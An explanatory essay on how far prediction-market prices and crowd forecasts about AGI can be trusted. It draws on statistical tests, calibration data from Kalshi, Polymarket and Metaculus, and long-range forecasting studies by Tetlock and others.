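Traders will get an outcome when AGI arrives or a deadline passes without it, but they will learn little from one outcome about who was right. If a trader initially thinks Ann and Ben are equally likely to be right, a Yes raises the chance that Ann is right to 62%, and a No lowers it to 44%. The money moves in the same proportions.

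Statisticians have a standard way to calculate how many outcomes it would take. Suppose a market prices many contracts at 25 cents and someone suspects that 40% of them really pay out. They want at most a 5% risk of a false alarm if 25% is right, and an 80% chance of noticing if 40% is right. The normal distribution turns these two requirements into the multipliers 1.645 and 0.842, and the number of independent contracts needed is

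*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.25 × 0.75) + 0.842 × √(0.40 × 0.60)) / (0.40 − 0.25)]²

= [(0.712 + 0.412) / 0.15]² ≈ 56.

With 56 contracts, a true rate of 25% would produce 14 Yes outcomes on average, and 20 or more would be surprising. A true rate of 40% would produce about 22. Smaller errors take far longer to find, because telling 40% from 35% would require about 570 contracts.

Even a large, deliberate effort produces resolved questions slowly. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously. That is slightly more than the 56 needed for a single test at 25%, but the questions had different forecasts, so they couldn't all count towards the same test.

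AGI contracts with different deadlines all depend on the date AGI arrives, so having many of them doesn't provide many independent outcomes. If AGI arrives in 2029, contracts for "before 2028", "before 2030" and "before 2035" resolve No, Yes and Yes. If it arrives in 2033, they resolve No, No and Yes. Three independent questions could resolve in eight different combinations, but these three can resolve in only four. A trader who is wrong about the date may lose on several contracts at once, but that should count as one mistake. Copies of the contracts on other exchanges don't add independent outcomes.

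Manifold has a series of AGI markets with yearly deadlines, from 2023 into the 2030s. The rules of *Will we get AGI before 2029?* tie it to another Manifold market on the specific year AGI will arrive. If that market rules out every year up to the deadline, the contract resolves No. Several of these markets can therefore depend on one person's interpretation of one definition.

Milestone markets aren't fully independent of each other either. Todd lists forecasts of mathematics scores, programming scores and company revenue that were nearly all too low. A single surprise, that AI as a whole improved faster than expected, probably explains many of these misses. If *n* outcomes have a correlation of *r* with one another, their average is only as informative as

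*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent outcomes. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand questions are worth about ten. Even with a correlation of 0.02, no number of questions is worth more than 50, so the 56 needed to tell 40% from 25% would be out of reach.

### Selling before the answer arrives

Traders can reply that they don't have to wait for AGI to find out whether they are good at trading these contracts, because anyone who buys before a price rise can sell at a profit. In early February 2026, Yes on Kalshi's contract for an OpenAI announcement before 2030 was at 42%, according to Mammoth Times' *The Race to Singularity* (2026). By April it was at 44%. A trader who bought and sold at those prices would have made nearly 5% in about two months, before fees and the spread. Repeated trades like this would also move money from worse traders to better ones.

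Traders who make money before the contract resolves may be better at predicting other traders than at predicting AGI. Suppose Yes costs 30 cents and two traders both put the chance of AGI at 20%. One thinks Yes is too expensive and buys No for 70 cents. The other buys Yes anyway, expecting enthusiasm after the next model release to raise its price. If Yes rises to 40 cents, the second trader can sell for a gain of a third, while the first has lost 14% on paper. The economist John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick.

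In a good market, traders can profit from accurate predictions years before a contract resolves, because they can resell it. A month before the deadline, traders will have a fairly good idea of whether the contract will pay. A year before, they can profit by predicting the price in that final month, and earlier traders can profit by predicting the price a year before the deadline. This links each resale price to the outcome. But a ten-year contract needs a long chain of these trades, with informed buyers and sellers at every stage, and Kalshi's AGI contracts barely trade.

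Random trades can test whether a market works like this. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) points out that if prices reflect only the facts about an event, the effect of a random purchase should soon fade. On Manifold, the effects lasted for weeks. Someone who had bought just before one of those trades could have sold at a profit long afterwards without learning anything true about the event.

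Some forecasting projects deliberately reward people for predicting each other. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, asked about events as far away as 2100. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* explains that the tournament rewarded long-run forecasts with reciprocal scoring, which compares a forecaster's answers with those of other forecasters instead of with the outcome. Another option is a chained forecast that asks what a particular group will say about AGI in a year. The *Hurdles* essay warns that this adds layers of indirection. Both methods give quick feedback, but a forecaster who shares everyone else's mistake gets a good score.

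### Early deadlines that end in No

Some AGI contracts resolve every year, such as Polymarket's for 2025 and the earliest of Manifold's. Almost all have resolved No, as most people expected, so they provide limited evidence of traders' skill even though they are about AGI itself.

In late 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that a major laboratory would claim to have developed AGI that year. A No resolution on such a question does little to distinguish good forecasters from bad ones. If one trader said 1% and another said 5%, a No shifts the odds in favor of the first trader by a factor of only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04.

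An early No can also leave a large disagreement about later dates completely untouched. Consider three traders with different views on AGI.

| Trader | Before 2027 | Before 2030 | Wealth after No on "before 2027", relative to the sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 5% | 20% | 1.00 |
| Expects AGI soon | 30% | 70% | 0.74 |
| Expects a late surge | 5% | 70% | 1.00 |

The trader who expected AGI soon loses about a quarter of their wealth relative to the sceptic. But the first deadline doesn't show whether the sceptic or the trader who expects a late surge is more accurate, even though their probabilities for 2030 differ by 50 percentage points.

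A run of early Nos also tends to favour traders who say "not yet". The *Hurdles* essay gives the example of a disaster with a 2% chance of happening each year. People who say 0% will have a better record than people who say 2% until the disaster happens, which takes 50 years on average. Suppose the true chance of AGI is 10% a year, and two Kelly bettors with equal money put it at 10% and 2%. There is a 59% chance that AGI doesn't arrive in the first five years. If it doesn't, the trader who said 2% will then have 60% of the money, and the price of a contract on AGI arriving in the next year will have fallen from 6 cents to about 5, further from the correct price of 10 cents.

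The mechanism is working properly here. Five years without AGI are about one and a half times as likely if the chance is 2% a year as if it is 10%, so a sensible observer would also move toward the 2% estimate. If AGI arrives in the sixth year, the trader who said 10% ends up with more than three-quarters of the money, but by then nobody needs a market price to forecast when AGI will arrive.

### Checking a price without an outcome

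Economists can look for one kind of mistake before a question resolves. People who change their minds for good reasons should, on average, become more certain. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turn this into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. They define two quantities for a series of probabilities *p*₀, *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on.

- *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes, (*p*₁ − *p*₀)² + (*p*₂ − *p*₁)² and so on.
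- *Uncertainty reduction* is the fall in *p*(1 − *p*) from the start of the series to the end.

For someone who updates rationally, the expected values of the two are equal. The proof takes one line of algebra. When a belief changes from *p* to *p*′, movement minus uncertainty reduction is

(*p*′ − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *p*′(1 − *p*′)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p*′).

A rational person can't expect to change their mind in a particular direction, because if they did, they would already have changed it. The average of *p* − *p*′ is therefore zero, and so is the whole expression.

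Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin and the question of whether both will be heads. The probability starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, it falls to zero and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 5/16. The average is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75, the uncertainty at the start.

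Suppose an AGI contract's price goes from 30% to 50% and then to 40%. Its movement is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. Its uncertainty rises from 0.21 to 0.24, so the reduction is −0.03. The test is meant to detect this pattern, where the price moves and traders become less certain.

But one such path proves very little, because a perfectly rational market could follow it after good news and then bad news. The two quantities need to match only on average. A contract that starts at 30% is expected to have a total movement of 0.21 by the time it resolves, and this one has had less than a quarter of that so far. Under the strictest general bound that Augenblick and Rabin state as a formula, one could reject rationality with 95% confidence only if the movement passed about 2.5. A price would need more than 60 swings of 20 points each to get there.

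Too little movement is even harder to detect. Suppose a politician will win unless they make a gaffe, and could make one on any day of the campaign. As long as they don't, the rational probability of a win rises slightly every day. An AGI price that hardly moves for years could likewise result from careful trading or from no trading at all.

The test becomes useful when researchers combine many series. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using it only when the total movement is at least 3, which would take about 15 resolved contracts that started at 30%. They applied it to more than 3,000 forecasters who answered nearly 300 geopolitical questions between 2011 and 2014, and found that the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than they should have. On Betfair, a large betting exchange, prices for sports events moved about as much as they should have after Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid changes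 that looked like trading noise.

Excess price movement may be a bigger problem for AGI contracts than for sports betting. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence (*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, 2021). Most AI news is weak evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2035. A benchmark record or a chief executive's remark may justify moving the price by a fraction of a percentage point, so traders who moved it by three points would be overreacting.

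### Trying the test on AGI forecasts

News reports and tracking sites contain enough AGI prices to show how the test works, but far too few to give a result.

| Contract | Prices in 2026 | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2030 (Kalshi) | 42% in February, 44% in April | 0.0004 | −0.0028 | 0.0032 |
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 (Polymarket) | 14% in May, 12% in June | 0.0004 | 0.0148 | −0.0144 |

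The total movement is 0.0008, compared with the minimum of 3. Two prices per contract also miss every rise and fall in between.

The exchanges' full records would help, although daily prices from a thin market could mislead. If each recorded price is off by a random error of about two points, depending on whether a buyer or a seller initiated the last trade, every step adds 0.0008 to the expected movement. Over a year, daily prices would add 0.29, which is more than any contract should move in its lifetime, while monthly prices would add only about 0.01. Lockup can also move a price without any change in what traders believe. And contracts with different deadlines react to the same news, so a dozen of them would not count as a dozen independent series.

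Metaculus avoids the problems of thin trading and lockup, and some of its questions have long histories. *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016) opened in December 2016 and has attracted 2,800 forecasters. The forecast has reached 96%. If the crowd is rational, the squared changes in the forecast between now and resolution should add up to *p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is only 0.038 at that level. The forecast should therefore hardly move from now on, since a single fall to 76% would contribute 0.04.

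The best-known changes in AGI forecasts are changes in dates, which are harder to judge than changes in probabilities because dates aren't confined to a range of 0 to 100%. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the forecast for the first general AI system had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. In late 2025 it stood at June 2033. Whether the earlier jump of nearly 26 years was an overreaction depends on how uncertain the forecasters were to begin with. Augenblick and Rabin show that for a forecast of a number, the expected squared movement equals the expected fall in its variance. The jump squared is about 660. That would be very suspicious if the forecasters started with a standard deviation of 15 years (a variance of 225), but unremarkable if they started with one of 40 years (a variance of 1,600). The test also requires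 the mean date, but Metaculus reports the median.

A price can pass the test and still be wrong. Traders who reason perfectly from a mistaken picture of AI progress will pass, and so will traders who ignore some of the evidence. The test is also weakest for prices near 50%, where many of the AGI contracts with later deadlines trade, because the factor 2*p* − 1 is close to zero there. If Kalshi's 44-cent contract were certain to rise by ten points next month, its current price would be glaringly wrong, but the error would add only 0.012 to the expected difference, and the same error at 50 cents would add nothing.

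## Do crowd forecasts get worse as the horizon grows?

Almost no AGI contract with a distant deadline has resolved, but plenty of other long-dated questions have. If forecasts made two years ahead are nearly as accurate as those made two months ahead, it is easier to believe that the milestone record carries over to AGI contracts. But scores can get worse as the horizon grows for three reasons, only two of which should lower trust in AGI prices.

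### Three reasons for a worse score

The most obvious reason is that the distant future is harder to predict. Suppose a company says it will release a model by December. The public evidence might support a forecast of 95% a week before the deadline, but only 60% a year before. A forecaster who gives exactly those probabilities will have an average Brier score of 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475, at one week and 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, at one year. The one-year score is about five times worse, even though the forecaster made no mistake at either horizon.

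The price may also be biased. If traders believe 60% but capital lockup holds the price at 55 cents, the average score rises by 0.05², or 0.0025. Or traders may misjudge the evidence. If they believe 80% when the evidence supports 60%, the score rises by 0.2², or 0.04. Even this large error adds much less than the 0.19 from the extra uncertainty.

Bias and poor judgement count against the idea that accuracy carries over to long-dated contracts, because they make the price differ from what the evidence supports. Extra uncertainty doesn't have to make the price wrong. If 40% is the best estimate anyone could make for AGI before 2035, a price of 40 cents is as good as a price can be, and a reader who takes it to mean 40% isn't misled.

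Calibration can help distinguish the possible causes. If contracts priced at 80 cents pay out 90% of the time, the world's unpredictability does not explain the gap. Tying up traders' money until a contract resolves can explain part of it. Gebele and Matthes found this effect for near-certain contracts, though Maresca found only a small one with simulated traders.

A forecaster can be well calibrated and still have poor judgement. Suppose 30% of announced models arrive on time, and a forecaster says 30% for every one of them. That forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but has ignored everything that distinguishes punctual companies from late ones. The forecaster's scores would be the same if nobody could have told the companies apart. The only direct evidence of poor judgement would be another forecaster who did better on the same questions, equally far in advance.

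### Why long-dated questions can look easier

Comparing short questions with long ones can even give the wrong sign. Here are two invented questions.

| Question | Forecast at opening | Score | Forecast a week before the deadline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the company release its model this month? (Yes) | 50% | 0.25 | 80% | 0.04 |
| Will a government nationalise an AI company within two years? (No) | 10% | 0.01 | 1% | 0.0001 |

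The forecast improved on both questions as the deadline approached. The opening forecast on the first question, made one month ahead, scored 0.25 (lower is better), while the one on the second, made two years ahead, scored 0.01. The second question was easier because dramatic events are rare, so the gap doesn't show that people predict better two years ahead than one month ahead.

Real data show the same problem. For *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the blogger niplav collected about 48,000 forecasts from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook, an older site where hobbyists record their predictions. Across all forecasts, accuracy was almost unrelated to distance. The correlation between distance and Brier score was 0.02 on Metaculus, where distant forecasts were very slightly worse, and −0.02 on PredictionBook, where they were very slightly better. Comparing whole questions by how long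 they had been open gave correlations of −0.01 on Metaculus, which was indistinguishable from zero, and −0.05 on PredictionBook.

Within individual questions, however, niplav found that later forecasts were on average more accurate than earlier ones on both sites. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. The PredictionBook result held only after niplav dropped questions with fewer than ten forecasts, because lines fitted to two or three points gave absurd slopes.

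niplav also tried to estimate how far ahead forecasts become no better than chance, which would be a very useful number for AGI contracts. For Metaculus the answer was 3.6 years with one type of curve and 75 days with another. For PredictionBook it was 18 years or less than a day. Both curves must end at a score of 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, so the data had little say in where they were heading. The target is also wrong for rare events. Someone who knows only that 5% of such events happen can answer 5% every time and score 0.0475 at any distance.

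The forecasts in this dataset were also mostly short-range, with a median horizon of about four months on both sites and three-quarters looking less than a year ahead. The longest was just under four years on Metaculus and just over ten on PredictionBook. Only the Metaculus data are directly comparable to a contract price, because they are the crowd's combined forecast rather than individual guesses like those on PredictionBook.

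Scoring the same question at several distances from resolution removes most of the distortion caused by some questions being harder than others. Another problem remains with questions of the form "Will X happen by this date?", which resolve early if X happens. Suppose 100 such contracts open at 50 cents with a year to run, and half the events happen at various times during the year. The opening prices are perfectly calibrated. But if a researcher sorts the contracts by how long they lasted, every contract that lasted the full year resolved No and every shorter one resolved Yes. The 50-cent price then looks far too high at twelve months and far too low at shorter horizons. Researchers can avoid this by measuring the horizon to the deadline, which traders knew at the time, instead of to the resolution date. AGI contracts have the same form, so anyone who scores them will face the same choice.

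### What 353 million trades show

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* contains the largest body of evidence on how calibration changes with distance. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades in about 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025. Le sorted the Kalshi trades into six domains, nine distances from the contract's close and four trade sizes, which makes 216 groups. For each group, Le fitted the equation

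logit(*P*) = *a* + *b* × logit(*p*),

where *p* is the price, *P* is the fitted chance that the contract pays, and logit(*x*) is the logarithm of the odds, *x*/(1 − *x*). The intercept *a* shows whether events happened more or less often than prices implied across the board. The slope *b* shows whether prices were too cautious or too extreme.

When *a* is zero, the equation raises the odds to the power *b*, the slope. A price of 70 cents means odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. If the slope is 1, the price is right. If the slope is 1.32, the true odds are 2.33^1.32, or about 3.06, which is a probability of 75%. At the same slope, a contract priced at 30 cents has a true chance of 25%. Prices are therefore too close to 50% when the slope is above 1 and too far from it when the slope is below 1.

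The average slope across the groups was 0.99 for trades in the last hour before the close and 1.32 for trades more than a month before it. The slope differed a lot between domains, as a selection of Le's figures shows. The Polymarket column covers only the three domains with enough comparable markets.

| Domain | Kalshi, last hour | Kalshi, 2 days to a week | Kalshi, a week to a month | Kalshi, over a month | Polymarket, over a month |
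|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 | 1.08 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 1.34 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 1.07 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 | – |
| Weather | 0.69 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 | – |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 | – |

The general drift towards 50% at long range matches Page and Clemen's results on Intrade and is what lockup should produce. But lockup can't be the whole explanation, because political prices on Kalshi were too close to 50% even in the last hour, when waiting for the money costs almost nothing, while entertainment prices more than a month out were about right. Le suggests that strong convictions on both sides keep political prices near 50%, and that weather traders overreact to the latest forecast, but the data can't confirm either explanation.

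The table mixes short-lived and long-lived questions, because different contracts trade at different distances from resolution. Le checked whether this mattered by following 2,859 contracts that people traded at all four distances. In politics the slope was 1.34 in the last day, 1.24 up to a week out, 1.34 up to a month and 1.63 beyond that. In sports it rose from 0.89 to 1.37. So in these two domains the bias grows with distance even on the same contracts. Results for cryptocurrency and weather were erratic, because few of their contracts last that long and those few are unusual.

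The slopes are also less precise than you would expect from 353 million trades, because trades on the same event tend to be right or wrong together. Allowing for this made the standard errors about 50 times larger. Le estimates that roughly half of the variation between groups is noise. Le also measures the horizon back from each contract's close, so contracts that closed early because the event happened could distort the figures for long horizons, although the intercept should absorb part of that distortion.

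Political markets also show why a Brier score alone can't answer the question. They had the worst calibration of the six domains but the best Brier score, 0.119 against 0.174 for cryptocurrency, because their prices were much better at separating events that happened from events that didn't. The prices were informative but too close to 50%. On Kalshi, this bias was stronger in large trades. Political trades of more than 100 contracts had a calibration slope of 1.74, compared with 1.19 for single-contract trades. Polymarket showed no reliable difference by trade size.

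None of Le's six domains is technology or AI. On Polymarket, technology launches fall under "Other", which holds 42.5% of the markets and which Le left out of the comparison. When Le tried to predict one domain's slopes from the other five, the predictions were poor, so a reader can't assume that AI behaves like the average of the six.

The longest time category is "over a month", which groups together contracts with five weeks to run and contracts with two years. The Kalshi records run from July 2021 to December 2025, and only resolved contracts count, so no price is more than four and a half years from its outcome. Many AGI contracts have longer than that left to run.

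If the slopes did apply, the correction to an AGI price would be moderate. In June 2026, Yes on Kalshi's contract for any company announcing AGI before 2030 cost 71 cents. The average slope of 1.32 would turn that into 77%. For political contracts more than a month out, Kalshi's slope would turn it into 82% and Polymarket's into 73%. These differences would matter to a trader, but they are smaller than the 27-point gap between Kalshi's two AGI contracts for the same deadline. Slopes from sports or politics also can't reveal whether traders all overestimate AI progress for the same reason.

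### The record on AI questions

The best-known test on AI questions is now mainly of historical interest. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 had resolved by June 2023. An Open Philanthropy analyst compared the crowd's score on each resolved question with the time between the question's closing to new forecasts and its resolution. Scores didn't change as this gap grew, even after allowing for the type of question. Forecasts for about two years ahead did about as well as forecasts for less than one.

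The test was too weak to be reassuring. The average score was 0.70 on a logarithmic scale where higher is better and zero means no better than treating every outcome in the allowed range as equally likely. The 95% interval for the effect of distance ran from −0.002 to 0.002. If the unit was a day, as seems likely, one extra year could have raised or lowered the score by about 0.7, as much as the entire average. The data were therefore consistent with no decline and with a decline that would wipe out the crowd's advantage over guessing within a year. The test also compared different questions, so differences other than distance may have affected the scores.

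Accuracy was unimpressive at every horizon. About 70% of the forecasts beat a uniform guess, but their average score of 0.70 was far below the 2.17 for all Metaculus questions of this type, even though forecasters could win prize money. A group of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts had averaged 1.77 on the 11 resolved questions of the same type in an earlier AI series. Those questions may have been easier, so the higher score doesn't prove that the group was better.

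Forecasters also erred in different directions, expecting too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Across all the questions, these errors roughly cancelled, and the analyst found no overall bias. The price of an AGI contract depends on how a trader combines benchmarks, computing power and much else into one date, so the errors could just as easily add up as cancel.

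In 2023, Metaculus reviewed its record on 152 resolved AI questions. The 64 yes-or-no questions had a Brier score of 0.207, and Metaculus concluded that its forecasts clearly beat naive guesses. Most of these forecasts came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when AI was a much smaller business. Metaculus also cautioned that accurate knowledge of what drives AI progress, such as access to hardware, might not be enough to forecast when AGI will arrive.

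Far more AI questions have resolved since the 2023 analyses, and Metaculus keeps the history of each crowd forecast. A researcher could score the crowd at 24, 12, 6 and 1 months before the deadline on every AI question that was open for at least two years. If calibration held up at 24 months, that would be better evidence than the 2023 analyses that accuracy carries over to longer horizons, though it would still cover only part of the horizon of a 2035 contract.

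### Why there is so little evidence for horizons of decades

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, examined the track record of forecasts for ten or more years ahead. Many old forecasts exist, but he concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from them.

Many long-range forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 said that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asked whether that would include a machine that does well on IQ tests and nothing else, or one that beats people at chess. Other forecasts are precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and older in 2000, but two later sources gave substantially different figures, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and older.

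Old forecasts also rarely come with probabilities, so if half of someone's predictions came true, we can't tell whether they were well calibrated at 50% confidence or badly overconfident at 90%. The forecasts usually have no baseline for comparison, such as a simple extrapolation of the trend, so an impressive record may consist of easy predictions. Many forecasters had little reason to be careful, since nobody planned to check their answers. Even where one method did better than another, Muehlhauser could seldom tell why from the studies. He also commissioned a follow-up to one of them, focused on long-range forecasts, but its results were hard to learn from for some of the same reasons.

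AGI contracts avoid several of these faults. They will be much easier to score than the forecasts of 1964 because they have a probability, a deadline and written rules. Traders on the real-money exchanges also have an incentive to be right. But readers will have to wait until the 2030s for those scores, and most of the older forecasts that might have helped them now are unusable.

Muehlhauser found a little evidence in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament that began in 2011. A footnote to the review, on Open Philanthropy's website, describes an unpublished chart of how often forecasters were on the right side of 50%. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance. Superforecasters did substantially better than chance, and about as well at 375 days as at 125. Muehlhauser thought this was at least compatible with a slow decline over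 longer periods. But only long-running questions have forecasts from 375 days out, and those questions may have been easier.

Muehlhauser also examined the often-repeated claim that the accuracy of expert predictions declines towards chance within five years. The claim comes from an earlier project by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts for political and economic forecasts in the 1980s and 1990s. Accuracy fell as the horizon grew, but Muehlhauser found the differences smaller than the claim had led him to expect. A few of Tetlock's questions had much longer deadlines, and the last of the 25-year questions came due in 2022.

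### Forecasts for 25 years ahead

*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored two sets of forecasts. In 1988, 13 people estimated how likely each of 21 countries and groups was to declare itself a nuclear power, with a verified test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered the same question for a similar list, and also estimated the chance of a border change or secession in 40 cases. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points. Nearly two-thirds of their answers were zero.

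Tetlock and colleagues counted people as experts if they had studied the subject professionally, which gave them 15 experts on nuclear weapons and 9 on borders.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Questions at each distance | 42 | 40 |
| Changes within 25 years | 5 (12%) | 9 (23%) |
| Average Brier score, experts | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Average Brier score, non-experts | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Rise in the score per extra year of distance | 0.002 | 0.005 |

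Scores got worse at longer horizons in both subjects, and did so two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. We can use the nuclear weapons questions to estimate how much of the decline came from added uncertainty. One of the 42 questions resolved Yes within 5 years, four within 10 and five within 25. Someone who knew these totals in advance but couldn't tell one country from another would have scored 0.023, 0.086 and 0.105. Those scores rise by about 0.08 between 5 and 25 years, while the forecasters' scores rose by about 0.04. The questions' difficulty therefore grew more than the forecasters' errors did, so there is no sign here that judgement collapsed at longer horizons.

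The gap between experts and non-experts does reveal poor judgement, because both groups faced the same questions. Tetlock and colleagues split the Brier score into

calibration error + uncertainty − resolution,

where uncertainty depends only on how often the event happened, and resolution measures how well the forecasts separated the cases that happened from the rest. On nuclear weapons, the experts' figures were 0.002 + 0.078 − 0.046 = 0.034. The non-experts were almost as well calibrated, with an error of 0.003, but their resolution was only 0.023. Their forecasts captured half as much of the difference between countries, and a calibration chart would hardly have shown it. On borders, experts and non-experts had nearly identical figures.

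Averaging many people's answers beat the typical individual at every time horizon, and the benefit was largest at 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that much of the disagreement at that horizon was random noise, which averaging removes. This is encouraging for a site like Metaculus, which combines the views of hundreds of people on AGI, but less so for a barely traded contract with a handful of active accounts.

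Most forecasters also underestimated how risk builds up. If an event has a 10% chance in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. People who gave 10% or more for the first five years mostly gave lower chances for later dates than this formula implies. They seem to have started from their first answer and adjusted it too little. On Kalshi, a contract on any company announcing AGI cost 71 cents for "before 2030" and only 73 cents for "before 2031". Lockup or thin trading could explain this small gap, but so could traders starting from the nearer deadline and adding too little for the extra year.

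Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small and that they chose slow-moving subjects, in which between 5% and 25% of cases would change over 25 years, to give forecasters some chance of success. They point out that nobody could have named the US president 25 years ahead. They attribute any long-range skill they found to asking easy questions in a calm period of history.

### What this means for an event that has never happened

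AGI resembles the nuclear question in some ways. A few known organisations are trying to build it, and outsiders can observe some of their spending. The resolution criteria are also similar. A country had to declare its weapons for the nuclear question to resolve Yes, so Israel, which was on the 1988 list, counted as a No even though it had long had the bomb. Forecasters had to predict which countries would announce a weapon as well as which could build one, and traders in OpenAI's AGI contract also have to predict an announcement.

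But the nuclear forecasters could look back on several countries that had built the bomb and compare 21 candidates with one another. Much of the experts' advantage came from ranking those candidates. A contract on whether AGI arrives before 2035 has no earlier cases and nothing to rank. Expertise also helped with nuclear weapons but not with borders, and this was clear only after the outcomes were known, so nobody can say in advance which of the two AGI will resemble.

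The closest match in the study is a question from 1997 on whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which had not happened since 1945. The proliferation experts put the chance at 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, while the other forecasters said 13% and 18%. No such attack occurred, so the experts got the better average score, 0.01 against 0.06. If one had occurred before 2007, they would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73. The experts' lead therefore rests on a single outcome, which would have been the most likely one even if the higher estimates were correct. AGI contracts that resolve No early favour the sceptics in the same way.

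The same people also gave 50-year and 100-year estimates, which nobody can score until 2047 and 2097. The two groups agreed almost exactly, at 29% and 30% for 2047 and 40% and 42% for 2097, so even a reader who completely trusted the experts' better record would have had no reason to change the 2097 estimate.

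## Do people who forecast well over one year judge AGI better?

No outcome can yet show whose views on AGI are best, but many other forecasting questions have resolved, and the people who did well on them are easy to find. If their skill extends to AGI, a reader could follow their estimates instead of a thinly traded price. That requires skill to last from one batch of questions to the next, and to carry over to a question that is much further away and unlike anything the forecaster has practised on. Tournaments offer good evidence that skill lasts, but very little that it carries over to such a question.

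### How long a good record lasts

Most superforecasters earned the label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored it from 2011 to 2015. Some people in the top 2% of any contest are lucky, but if luck explained everything, the group would have fallen back to average accuracy the next year. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that superforecasters kept up their accuracy over three consecutive years of the tournament.

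*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports that the combined forecasts of superforecasters had an error score of 0.146, about a quarter lower than the 0.195 for the combined forecasts of ordinary participants. It also notes that superforecasters are a small minority of the people who had volunteered to forecast, and that tournament questions are much tidier than most real problems.

Forecasting skill seems to carry over between subjects to some extent. Levermore (2023), who scored an old survey of AI experts, quotes an earlier review that found some evidence of this. According to the review, that might be a reason to expect good short-term forecasters to do well over the long term too, but Levermore had found no evidence either way.

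How much weight a good one-year record deserves on AGI depends on how strongly accuracy on one-year questions correlates with accuracy on AGI. If scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the top 2% is about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. If accuracy in one year has a correlation of 0.5 with accuracy in the next, that person can expect to be 1.2 standard deviations above the mean next year, ahead of about 89% of the field. If accuracy on one-year questions has a correlation of only 0.1 with accuracy on AGI, the same person can expect to be ahead of about 60% of the field on AGI, and their view would deserve only slightly more weight than anyone else's. Both correlations are illustrative, and nobody has measured the second.

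The same gap exists for AI forecasters. Alexander reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers don't yet know how quickly their performance declines on other kinds of questions.

### What the 2022 tournament found

The XPT, a tournament on existential risk, was partly meant to test whether people who forecast accurately over the short term tend to share a view of the long term. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked in four stages, and the organisers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

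Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views. Track records were one of the few remaining ways to judge which group to trust.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose average score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

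Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Neither rule is much help with AGI. "No change" means that AGI never arrives, and there is no agreed measure of progress towards AGI, so there is no trend to extend. People may therefore still be able to improve on the rules when forecasting AGI, but the XPT record can't be used as proof of this, because forecasters could score well on its questions with little more than these rules.

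### Accuracy and beliefs about the long run

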